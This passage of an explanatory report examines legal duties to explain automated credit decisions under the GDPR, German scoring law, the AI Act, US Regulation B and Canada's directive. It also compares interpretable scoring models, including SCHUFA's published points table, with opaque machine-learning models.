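The word "result" is also ambiguous when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. For a credit agency the result is the score, while for the person it is the refusal. The agency may not know what score its client requires, so it could truthfully report how each change affects the score without telling the person whether any of those changes would have been enough to avoid the refusal.

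The judgment requires an explanation to give the principles "actually applied", which seems to exclude one that is merely plausible. But it does not set how much error is allowed. A lender that explains a decision using an approximation of its model might put the necessary income at £44,000 when the model requires £45,000, and the judgment does not settle whether that is close enough.

The largest gap is in CK's ability to check the explanation herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to determine its accuracy. The judges confirmed that she may check her own data under the general right of access in Article 15, but they gave her no comparable way to check the logic. Where the organisation invokes secrecy, the authority or court will see the underlying material and can test the explanation, but CK may have to rely on them to do so.

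An organisation could still turn the judgment into tests that it runs before it sends an explanation:

- **Inputs.** The notice lists all the personal data the model read, with the values it read. An engineer can compare the notice with a log of the decision.
- **Version.** The stored model, run again on the stored data, reproduces the score that the client received. Dun & Bradstreet would apparently have failed this test.
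- **Variations.** For each change described in the notice, the model produces the stated result when an engineer runs it on the altered data.
- **Readability.** People without technical training can read the notice and correctly answer questions about which data counted and what would have changed the result.

The Court did not prescribe these tests, but an organisation that fails the second can hardly claim to have explained the procedure it actually applied, and one that fails the third has given the person false information.

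### When a score counts as a decision

All of this applies only if there was an automated decision. Credit agencies long argued that they only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026). If its argument had succeeded, a refused borrower might not have been owed an explanation of the score by anyone, because the bank had not calculated it and the agency had not made the decision.

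The CJEU rejected the argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court ruled that an agency's automated calculation of a probability can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the value is decisive for what a third party then does, such as granting a loan. The duty to explain therefore applies to the agency that holds the model.

German courts then disagreed about who had to prove that a score had been decisive. LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, considered the case of a woman who had applied to several banks for loans of around €2,500 to €3,000 and was refused each time (*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, judgment of 29 April 2025). The court presumed that companies which pay for scores are guided by them, and left it to the agency to show otherwise. It thought it highly unusual for a firm in mass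 consumer business to review a case individually after a bad score. The woman still had to show that a particular company had turned her down.

A higher court in the same state, OLG Bamberg, took a narrower view in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). It announced that it intended to dismiss the appeal of someone who suspected that they had lost a tenancy because of a score. The court refused to shift the burden of proof to the credit agency, because the agency did not know the landlord's reasoning. It observed that a private landlord may have many other reasons, including another applicant's offer to pay more rent.

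Four people asked the credit agency SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden later ordered it to disclose how it weighted the factors. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, overturned the Dresden rulings on 21 October 2026 because nobody had established whether the scores had harmed the claimants. But the federal judges also made such harm easier to prove. If an agency sends a company a score and the company turns the person down at about the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive. The agency can rebut this presumption, according to *Verbraucher aufgepasst* (2026).

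The federal judges also found SCHUFA's 2023 answers inadequate. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) describes these answers as tables of scores, rating levels and payment probabilities, with a reference to further information online. The Dresden court must now decide again whether the four claimants are entitled to an explanation and, if so, how much it must contain.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects to the condition that the person must first suffer a disadvantage. She argues that the court has turned a right to know into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Her objection has force for people who want to correct a problem before applying for a flat. They can still request a copy of their data, and may find a wrong entry, but under this ruling they cannot insist on learning how the agency weighs it.

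### One court's attempt at a precise order

The Bayreuth court specified what an explanation must contain in more detail than the CJEU had. It ordered the agency to disclose each score it had sent to a company that then refused the woman, the data behind that score, and what the score would have been with each item of data left out in turn. If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to report the score with all of them left out together. The court also awarded the woman €3,000, mainly for her sense of powerlessness at not knowing which data counted against her. It accepted that the companies might have refused her even if the process had been properly explained.

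LG Bayreuth based this order on the CJEU's remark about variations. The judges considered a mathematical derivation useless to the woman but valuable to competitors. They found that a list of altered scores would help her avoid behaviour that counts against her, without allowing anyone to rebuild the system.

An engineer could almost implement this, but would first have to decide what "without" an item means, because a model usually needs a value for every feature. If leaving out an item means that it earns no points, the applicant with 500 points still scores 500 in all three tests, because none of her entries had earned any. The report would make it seem that nothing in her file mattered. If it means replacing the item with the favourable answer, she scores 510, 510 and 550.

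Even the second version can mislead her, because it makes the missed payment look like the main problem when the lender would still refuse her without it. She could reach 600 points only with both a long history and a low balance, and testing one item at a time would not reveal that. The order to combine similar items does not clearly help, since history and balance are different kinds of data and each changes the score slightly on its own. To prevent this result, a court would have to specify the replacement values and also require tests of combinations.

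OLG Bamberg instead stressed the limits of the duty, saying that the right does not extend to every processing step and the algorithms behind it. The two positions are compatible, because a list of altered scores reveals neither the steps nor the algorithms. But they give agencies very different impressions of how much work an adequate answer involves.

### Germany's new rule for scores

German legislators have since written a more specific duty, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which takes effect on 20 November 2026. Its wording appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Parliament passed the act introducing it on 17 April, on the committee's recommendation, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026).

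The section covers scores that predict a person's behaviour for a decision about a contract with her, as well as credit agencies' scores of her ability and willingness to pay. On request, whoever produces the score must tell her in clear and simple language:

- which of her personal data and which criteria it used;
- how it weighted the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria relative to one another, that most strongly influence the score;
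- how informative the specific score is;
- which scores it produced and who received them.

It must keep the necessary information for one year. The person may also contest a decision based on the score, present her own view and have a human decide. Some inputs are banned, including age, sex, name, addresses, data from social networks, and payments into and out of bank accounts. An auditor can check compliance with such a ban more easily than with a duty to be "meaningful", at least where the model uses the data directly.

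The duty to disclose weightings is harder to apply to a model whose criteria interact. In the scoring rule, the value of a long account history depends on the card balance, so a lender could report the average value across all its customers or the value for the person who asked. The section refers to the criteria that most influence "the" score, which could mean either.

Commentators also disagree about whether the new right depends on a prior refusal. Reuters reports that it does not. Hubrig expects little improvement, because she thinks the section follows the GDPR closely and still requires the score to have been decisive. The wording supports Reuters on prior refusal, since the paragraph on disclosure mentions a request but no refusal. A court might still interpret the right as applying only when companies rely heavily on this type of score.

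SCHUFA plans to comply for all credit scores that matter when people enter into contracts, according to *Verbraucher aufgepasst*. It introduced a simpler score in March 2026 but will keep older scores in use until the end of 2028 at the latest. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that for older scores calculated from 20 November, SCHUFA will add the most heavily weighted criteria and an indicator of forecast quality to the free data copy.

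### The AI Act and the proposed change to Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

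Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it does not require the decision to be solely automated. A bank whose loan officer follows a model's recommendation could therefore owe an explanation. The duty falls on the bank, not the company that built the system. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It is no more specific than the GDPR about what the explanation must contain or how accurate it must be.

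It is no longer clear when the Article 86 right to an explanation takes effect. Under the original timetable, people could use it from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date is the relevant one for credit. Because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, a borrower might argue that her right already applies. A bank could reply that it makes little sense to enforce a right about high-risk systems before the rules that classify them take effect. Preparing now would be safer for a bank than relying on that reply.

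Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would give lenders more certainty that they may automate decisions, but would not by itself remove the need to explain the results.

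### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had a more concrete duty for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. A lender may not simply write that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

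The official interpretation of Regulation B adds rules that an engineer can test. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors that the system scored. The lender in the first section, whose model uses only postcodes, would break this rule by giving low income as a reason. A lender also may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would find its connection with creditworthiness obscure. Regulators have thus required credit notices to give the real reasons for a decision, while Hadfield and her critics still debate whether explanations in general must do so.

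The lender must state its reasons truthfully but need not give much detail. According to the official interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. A lawful notice may therefore not tell an applicant how much would have to change. The regulation does not prescribe a single method for choosing the principal reasons, although the interpretation describes acceptable ways of comparing an applicant with others.

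For the applicant with 500 points, a notice that listed only the missed payment would be hard to defend, because no applicant reaches 600 points without a long history and a low balance. A notice naming all three features would be accurate, but it would not tell her that two of them together would have been enough. She has no general right to test the model, but if the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy so she can check the facts in it.

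The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance on complex models in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders could not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by claiming that an algorithm was too complex to understand, and that they could not simply choose the closest item on a sample form if it did not reflect the actual reason. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew both documents along with dozens of others, but the regulation and its official interpretation remained in place, including the requirement to give actual reasons.

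The Bureau's April 2026 rule on Regulation B deals mainly with matters other than explanations. The version proposed in November 2025 would end liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm protected groups, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict credit programmes reserved for disadvantaged groups. It would not change the duty to give reasons. Adverse action notices could become more important to people who suspect discrimination, because statistics about unequal outcomes would carry less legal weight under the Act, but a list of up to four factors gives them little information.

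### Duties that rise with the stakes in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not private lenders, but it is useful here because it ties the explanation to the harm a decision can do. A department fills out a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and its answers determine which of four levels its system falls under. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible. Level IV covers decisions with very high impact, whose effects may be irreversible.

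Under the 2019 version of the Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department with a level I system could explain its common results in general terms, for example on an FAQ page. At level II, it had to explain a refusal of a benefit or service to anyone who asked. At levels III and IV, it had to include an explanation with every refusal, and a human had to make the final decision. Higher levels also required review by outside experts or other qualified reviewers.

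Explaining decisions automatically rather than on request may matter more than adding a paragraph of detail, because few people use rights that they have to invoke themselves. A weakness of the scheme is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system. Outsiders can challenge the resulting level because the assessment is published, though they may lack the facts to do so. The 2019 duty to give a "meaningful" explanation also did not specify how accurate the explanation had to be, so a higher level required more explanation but not a stricter test of its accuracy.

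### The duties compared

| Legal source | Who can claim an explanation | What they are owed | How specific it must be | How they can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects, including a decisive credit score | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Specific to her result; showing the effect of varied data may suffice, but the Court set no rule for choosing variations | She can check her data; an authority or court can examine material the organisation claims is secret |
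| Section 37a, Germany, from 20 November 2026 | A person whom a company or credit agency scores; commentators dispute whether the score must have been decisive | Data, criteria, the most influential weightings, the score's informative value, and its recipients | Fixed list of contents; unclear whether weightings are general or personal | She can compare the answer with her data and have a human being review a decision |
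| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system, even if a human being took part | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No fixed list and no stated standard of accuracy | Article 86 gives her no separate means of testing the explanation |
| Regulation B, United States | An applicant whom a lender refuses credit | The actual principal reasons, either in the notice or on request | Usually up to four named factors; no need to state how they counted or what would have to change | She can check her credit report; regulators can compare notices with the model |
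| Canada's directive, 2019 version | A person affected by a federal department's automated decision | A general explanation at level I; an explanation of a refusal on request at level II and automatically at levels III and IV | Rises with the system's impact | Published impact assessment; expert review at higher levels |

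## Using a model simple enough to publish whole

A lender can avoid much of the difficulty of explaining a model by choosing one that people can read. The published rule is then the explanation, and an applicant, an auditor or a court can use it to recompute any result. Computer scientists disagree about how much accuracy a lender gives up by doing this.

### Four kinds of readable model

Lenders have used points tables for decades. To build one, a lender takes records of past loans and divides each feature into ranges, such as accounts under two years old, from two to ten, and over ten. It then fits a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a sum:

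log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here P is the probability that the borrower repays, and each x equals 1 if she falls into a given range and 0 otherwise. Finally, the lender rescales the weights b into whole points, so that a reader can work out a score by addition. Under one common convention, 20 points double the odds of repayment, so 50 points for a clean payment record would multiply them by about 5.7.

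A rule list is a series of if-then statements, read from the top until one applies. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino et al., 2018) describes an algorithm that searches for the list with the lowest total of errors plus a fixed penalty for each rule. It discards groups of lists once it proves that none can beat the best found so far. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner keeps its method secret.

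A decision tree tests one condition at a time and branches on the result. Most algorithms grow it greedily, choosing at each step the test that best separates good cases from bad, although newer ones search for the best whole tree. A tree with two tests can reproduce every decision of the lender's scoring rule, because the lender approves an applicant if she has both a long account history and a low card balance, and only if she has both. A missed payment lowers her score by 50 points but never changes the outcome.

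Additive models keep the sum but replace each fixed weight with a curve, so that the tenth year of an account can count for less than the second. One widely used version, the explainable boosting machine, fits a very small tree to one feature to correct a little of the remaining error, moves to the next feature, and repeats this thousands of times. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve. The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that matter jointly and adds a two-way chart for each of the strongest pairs. To score an applicant, a reader looks up the applicant's values on each curve and chart and adds the results. Such a model could represent the scoring rule exactly, because the term 90hc involves only two features.

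Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one of its charts showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Doctors could see the asthma term and remove it. A large neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

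### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasons that an explanation matching a complex model in every case would compute the same thing, so the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that their explanation is wrong.

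This objection, like Babic and Cohen's, counts more against simplified copies of a model than against a statement about one case that somebody has checked by running the model. Such a statement is incomplete, which is a smaller fault than being false.

Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS can draw on as many as 137 items of information, and a clerk's typing error in one of them can affect a person's liberty without anyone noticing. A judge who knows a relevant fact may be unable to tell whether the score already reflects it, and so how to combine the two. The company that sells the tool profits from secrecy, while the tool's mistakes harm defendants.

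She disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least when each column of the data has a meaning, as in a loan file. People who can read a model find faults in it and in the data, and several rounds of correction may produce a better model. She concedes that readable models take more work, because the search for a good small model is computationally hard and needs people who know the field. She proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision where an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone selling an opaque model to report how well the interpretable alternatives performed.

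Why should a good simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer starts from an observation that the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001: on many data sets, a large number of quite different models are almost equally accurate. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, the set contains every model for which

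L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the extra error someone is prepared to accept. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argued that if this set is large, and simple models lie scattered throughout the space of possible models, at least one simple model probably falls inside it. Semenova and colleagues later linked the size of the set to noise. Loan repayment is noisy in this sense, because people lose jobs or fall ill after the lender has decided, and no amount of extra complexity predicts that from the application.

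The argument gives a lender a reason to look for a simple model, but the lender can learn whether one exists only by looking. Switching to a simple model that is as accurate as the complex one may also change which applicants are refused. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun, 2020) reports a model, built on recidivism data, that was only 1% less accurate than the best one yet gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. A lender that makes the switch should be able to defend its decisions to the applicants it newly refuses.

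### Measured gaps in accuracy

Most comparisons use AUC. For loans, this is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The pneumonia figures in the table come from Caruana and colleagues, and the others come from the developers of InterpretML, the Microsoft Research software that made explainable boosting machines popular. Random forests and boosted trees are hard to follow because they combine hundreds of decision trees.

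| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Additive model with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Customers leaving a telecom company | 0.849 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.852 |
| Fraudulent card payments | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The additive model matches or beats the opaque ones throughout. These results come from people with an interest in the method and cover only a handful of data sets, but an independent test is consistent with them. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty tabular data sets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. The form of the simple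 model matters, since logistic regression trails by 0.021 on the income data. A points table is closer to logistic regression than to an additive model with curves and pairs.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO published about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit and invited researchers to build models they could explain. Rudin's group entered a model made of small additive scores, one for each group of related features, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data.

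A newer competitor is the tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained on millions of artificial tables so that it can make predictions on a table it has not seen before. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) tested one called TabPFN on 29 classification data sets of at most 10,000 rows. Without any tuning, TabPFN scored 0.939, and CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree method, scored 0.752. These scores are AUC values rescaled on each data set so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, which can make a tiny difference in AUC look large.

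The same caution applies to later rankings. *TabArena* (Nick Erickson and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 51 data sets. Foundation models did best on the smaller ones, and explainable boosting machines finished behind the leading boosted trees. TabPFN-2.5 is a larger successor, and in November 2025 its developers reported that it beat XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree program, on every small or medium-sized classification data set when both ran on default settings. Winning on every data set shows that there is a gap, but not how large it is.

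The results support a narrower claim than Rudin's. On ordinary tabular data, good additive models come close to boosted trees, but the best opaque models now seem to be consistently more accurate. The margin varies with the data, so a lender has to measure it on its own loans. An extra half a percentage point of wrong decisions is a small difference in a research paper, but across 100,000 applicants it affects 500 people.

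TabPFN also has no formula that a lender could publish. The network takes the lender's past cases and the new application as input and produces a prediction in one pass, so the prediction depends on all of those cases as well as on the weights.

### Inputs that simple models handle badly

A points table works only if each column means the same thing in every case, and the pixels of an image do not. The brightness of one pixel cannot show whether a photograph contains a wolf, because the animal may stand anywhere in the frame. Researchers have built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of stored training pictures, and a person can look at the matches. However, a neural network still computes the similarity, so a person can inspect only the last step.

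Free text causes a similar problem. The simple mood-rating program in Springer and Whittaker's experiments added up a value for each word and so rated "not thrilled" as positive. A table could include "not thrilled" as its own entry, but language has far too many such combinations to list.

Simple models can fail even on tidy data when features interact. Thirty yes/no features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. An explainable boosting machine includes a few pairs, and a person can study their charts. If the outcome depends on dozens of combinations, the lender must either leave some out or publish a model too long to follow.

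### What simplicity costs in the example

To turn the scoring rule into a plain points table, the lender can replace its one interaction, 90hc, with 45h + 45c:

Points = 500 + 55h + 55c + 50p

Applicants with both a long account history and a low balance, or with neither, get the same score as under the original rule. Applicants with only one of the two get 45 points more. A long history used to add either 10 or 100 points, depending on the balance. It now adds 55, the midpoint, for everyone.

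| Features the applicant has | Original rule | Points table | Points table with 40 for payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500, refuse | 500, refuse | 500, refuse |
| h | 510, refuse | 555, refuse | 555, refuse |
| c | 510, refuse | 555, refuse | 555, refuse |
| p | 550, refuse | 550, refuse | 540, refuse |
| h and c | 610, approve | 610, approve | 610, approve |
| h and p | 560, refuse | **605, approve** | 595, refuse |
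| c and p | 560, refuse | **605, approve** | 595, refuse |
| h, c and p | 660, approve | 660, approve | 650, approve |

Two of the eight profiles change from refusal to approval. They cover people with a clean payment record who have either a long history or a low balance, but not both.

How much this costs depends on how many such applicants there are and how often they default. Suppose the lender earns €300 when a borrower repays and loses €2,700 when one defaults. It breaks even if 10% of the group default. At 8% it gains an average of €60 per loan, and at 15% it loses €150. But the original rule refused all of these applicants, so the lender has no record of how they repay. It could find out by approving a small random sample of them before it changes the rule.

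Borrowers can lose as well, since a person who defaults on a loan she could not afford is worse off than if the lender had refused her. The simpler rule is therefore easier to accept when loans are small and most of the newly approved applicants repay. It would be much harder to accept in a hospital, where switching two profiles from "treat" to "send home" could lead to deaths, or in a benefit system, if it cut off people who met the legal conditions.

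In this case, a simple model can reproduce all eight of the original rule's decisions. The last column does this by reducing the reward for a clean payment record from 50 points to 40. This is a small example of the Rashomon argument, since the first simple model fell short but a similar one matched the original decisions. The scores still differ, however. The original rule ranked an applicant with only a clean payment record above one with only a long history, and the new table reverses them. This matters to a lender that also sets interest rates by score, but not to one that only approves or refuses applicants.

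### SCHUFA publishes its points

On 17 March 2026 the German credit agency SCHUFA replaced the general score it showed to consumers with a single points table, which also began to replace the six industry scores it sold to companies. SCHUFA had calculated the old industry scores by assigning each person to statistical groups of people with similar data. The law firm PwC Legal writes in a client alert that the old method used about 250 data items and the new one uses twelve criteria. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, gives the earlier figure as about 100, and the trade association BIIA writes of 250 "possible" criteria, so the size of the cut depends on what one counts.

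The new score runs from 100 to 999. The table lists the criteria and maximum points as mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports them.

| Criterion | Maximum points | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | None on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one |
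| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan, or a short one |
| Property loan | 55 | Having one |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years, or no credit line |
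| Status of instalment loans | 19 | A loan repaid as agreed |

The maximum points for the criteria add up to 999. Anyone with an unpaid default on record, about 8% of people, gets no score under a single rule applied before the points are added. Those who have settled a default receive 100 points for the first criterion, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two, according to SCHUFA.

SCHUFA promises that people can calculate their score from their own data without statistical expertise, and the published points show that they can. For example, suppose a 22-year-old has never missed a payment and has repaid one instalment loan. She opened her first account four years ago (23 points), has no credit card (24), moved eight months ago (6), has confirmed her identity, and has applied for nothing in the past year. Her total is 753, which is in the "good" class. The "excellent" class starts at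 776 and includes 62% of people.

Companies have adopted the new score more slowly than the publicity suggested. By March 2026, about a quarter of the firms that had used the industry scores had switched, including eight of the 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching.

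### Was the old score more accurate?

The reform would be a good test of the dispute over accuracy if SCHUFA published the results. SCHUFA says that the new score predicts defaults well and that customers' own tests confirmed this, but PwC Legal's account of the claim gives no figures. SCHUFA also says that 83% of people stay in the same class, while 9% rise and 8% fall. Those numbers measure how often the old and new scores agree, but not which score was right about the other 17%.

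SCHUFA could settle the matter by calculating both scores for the same past borrowers, looking up who defaulted, and publishing the two AUC figures, ideally by age group. It appears to have the necessary data. WNOZ's *Schufa speichert historische Daten von Verbrauchern* (2026) reports that SCHUFA keeps a second collection of payment data, up to ten years old and covering perhaps 68 million people, to test new scoring methods. SCHUFA says it runs the tests itself and does not pass on the details. The consumer advocate Claudio Zeitz-Brandmeyer doubts that the data serve only for testing, because companies that receive them would be tempted to use them for credit decisions. Publishing a comparison of the two scores would at least fit SCHUFA's stated purpose for the collection.

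PwC Legal warns lenders that cutting the score to twelve criteria may make it less predictive, and that they may need other data or their own models to compensate. Some lenders already have access to such data. In September 2026 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR revealed that SCHUFA had been offering banks a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) reports that business customers can also buy further information from a pool of up to 40 features, such as the number of a person's loans. The magazine defends the practice in principle, arguing that a bank should not judge a €500,000 mortgage as it would a €5,000 consumer loan, but criticises SCHUFA for saying so little about it.

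SCHUFA replied that it had never announced there would be only one score. Hampel and Heck, in *Mehr Transparenz beim Schufa-Score?* (2026), point out that the company's spring press release opened with the words "ein Score" ("one score"). According to *Bericht* (2026), a FinanzNachrichten summary of the investigation, SCHUFA sends out the mortgage score about 300 times a week and the new score about 300,000 times. It expects the new score to make up about 80% of all scores by 2028, and it promises to show consumers the mortgage score once it becomes relevant to them in the property loan market. The hidden score is rarely used, but it is used for mortgages, the largest loans most people ever take out.

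### Complaints about a visible rule

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), is a qualitative analysis of especially striking cases from complaints that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. It gives no frequencies, so it does not show how many people have these problems.

Several people complained that their scores had fallen although their finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695, which is only "acceptable". The published table explains his score, because none of the twelve criteria measures savings or income. That explanation does not make the score a more sensible measure of whether he can pay.

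Others asked which factor had caused the drop and received only general information. SCHUFA answers that the old and new scores are not directly comparable. That is correct, but it reflects a limit of the reform. Itemising the change would require both formulas, and SCHUFA has published only the new one, so a person can work out why she has 753 points today but not why her old rating was better.

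Some disputes are about the data rather than the scoring rule. One man asked SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address, and it asked him for a registration certificate that he would have to pay for. He knew that the error could lower his score by up to 94 points, which he would have had to guess under the old scores.

People also objected to the criteria themselves. They lose points when they change banks to save fees or move for work, and a 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA was treating ordinary facts of being young as risks. SCHUFA has already softened some of the criteria. It now counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, and it says inquiries carry a weight of around 20%, down from 40% in the old bank score. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for how it treats contract changes.

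Biallo (2026) reports, citing SCHUFA, that the score does not use age, sex, origin or name. However, up to 244 of the 999 points depend on how long someone has lived at an address, held a credit card and been with a bank, and a young adult cannot have held a credit card for 15 years. Anyone can now see this in the published table, whereas an outsider would have needed thousands of scores to detect it under the old system. This is an improvement, but it does not change how many points young adults receive.

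### What the table leaves out

The table shows how many points each fact earns but not the evidence behind those numbers. For time at an address, SCHUFA explains that people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. It does not say how much more likely, whether the link holds for people who moved for a better job, or why 20 years should earn 94 points and ten years 63. In Vredenburgh's terms, SCHUFA has given a full causal explanation but very little of a normative one.

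A single action can also change a person's points on several criteria. Someone without a credit card has 24 points for that criterion, but SCHUFA gives her none for the first six months after she gets one. After a year she has 23, still one fewer than if she had never applied. The new card also counts among recent contracts, where she can lose more points. Although the score simply adds up the points for each criterion, advice to a consumer has to account for every criterion an action affects.

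The largest omission is what happens after SCHUFA delivers the score. Lenders vary widely in how much weight they give to credit agencies, according to a survey report on the science news service idw. In *Schufa stellt Bonitätssystem um* (2026), Christine Steffen of the consumer centre in North Rhine-Westphalia expects the score to be decisive in high-volume online retail and less so at banks, which know more about their customers. The article adds that people usually learn which score a company received only after it has refused them or offered them worse terms.

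The 22-year-old with 753 points can therefore verify her score exactly and still not know why a bank turned her down. The bank may require 776 points. It may have used an older industry score, bought extra data about her, or relied on its own model, with her score as one of many inputs. SCHUFA says it cannot tell her, because it does not know how its customers use what they buy. Only the bank can explain the refusal, and it has published nothing about how it decides.

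## Showing how different inputs would have changed the decision

A bank that keeps its rule secret can still tell an applicant how her data affected the result. This would meet the minimum set by Goodman and Flaxman, an account of how input features relate to predictions. But a feature can relate to a decision in several ways, and an applicant who mistakes one kind of relation for another may spend years on a change that doesn't affect the decision.

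### Correlation, dependence and cause

A lender who says that account history matters could mean that borrowers with long histories have repaid more often. This is a correlation in the lender's records, and a statistician can find it without running the model. The lender could also mean that the model's output changes when someone edits the history entry and leaves the rest of the file alone. This is dependence, and anyone who can run the model can test for it. Or the lender could mean that an applicant who keeps her account open for several more years will get the loan. This is a causal claim, and testing it takes more than the model, because other entries in her file will also change during those years.

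Low income correlates with refusals by the postcode lender from the first section, although its model doesn't use income as an input. Income can still be a cause of the lender's decisions. If a woman gets a raise and uses it to move to a district the model accepts, she gets the loan because of the raise.

A decision can also depend on a feature that has nothing to do with repayment. Goodman and Flaxman simulated populations in which white and non-white borrowers all had a 95% chance of repaying. Their hypothetical lender fitted a logistic regression to samples of 500 people and approved applicants only if it was confident that their chance of repaying was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the lender refused them because it had fewer of their records, which made its predictions for them less certain.

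Standard learning algorithms search for reliable associations, whether or not they are causal. Running a model therefore shows how its output depends on its inputs, but identifying causes requires knowledge from outside the model.

### Curves that vary one input

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw it, an analyst sets that input to the same value for everyone in a data set, leaves their other entries as they are, runs the model on all of them and averages the results. She then repeats this for a range of values. The height of the curve at value v is

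PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)]

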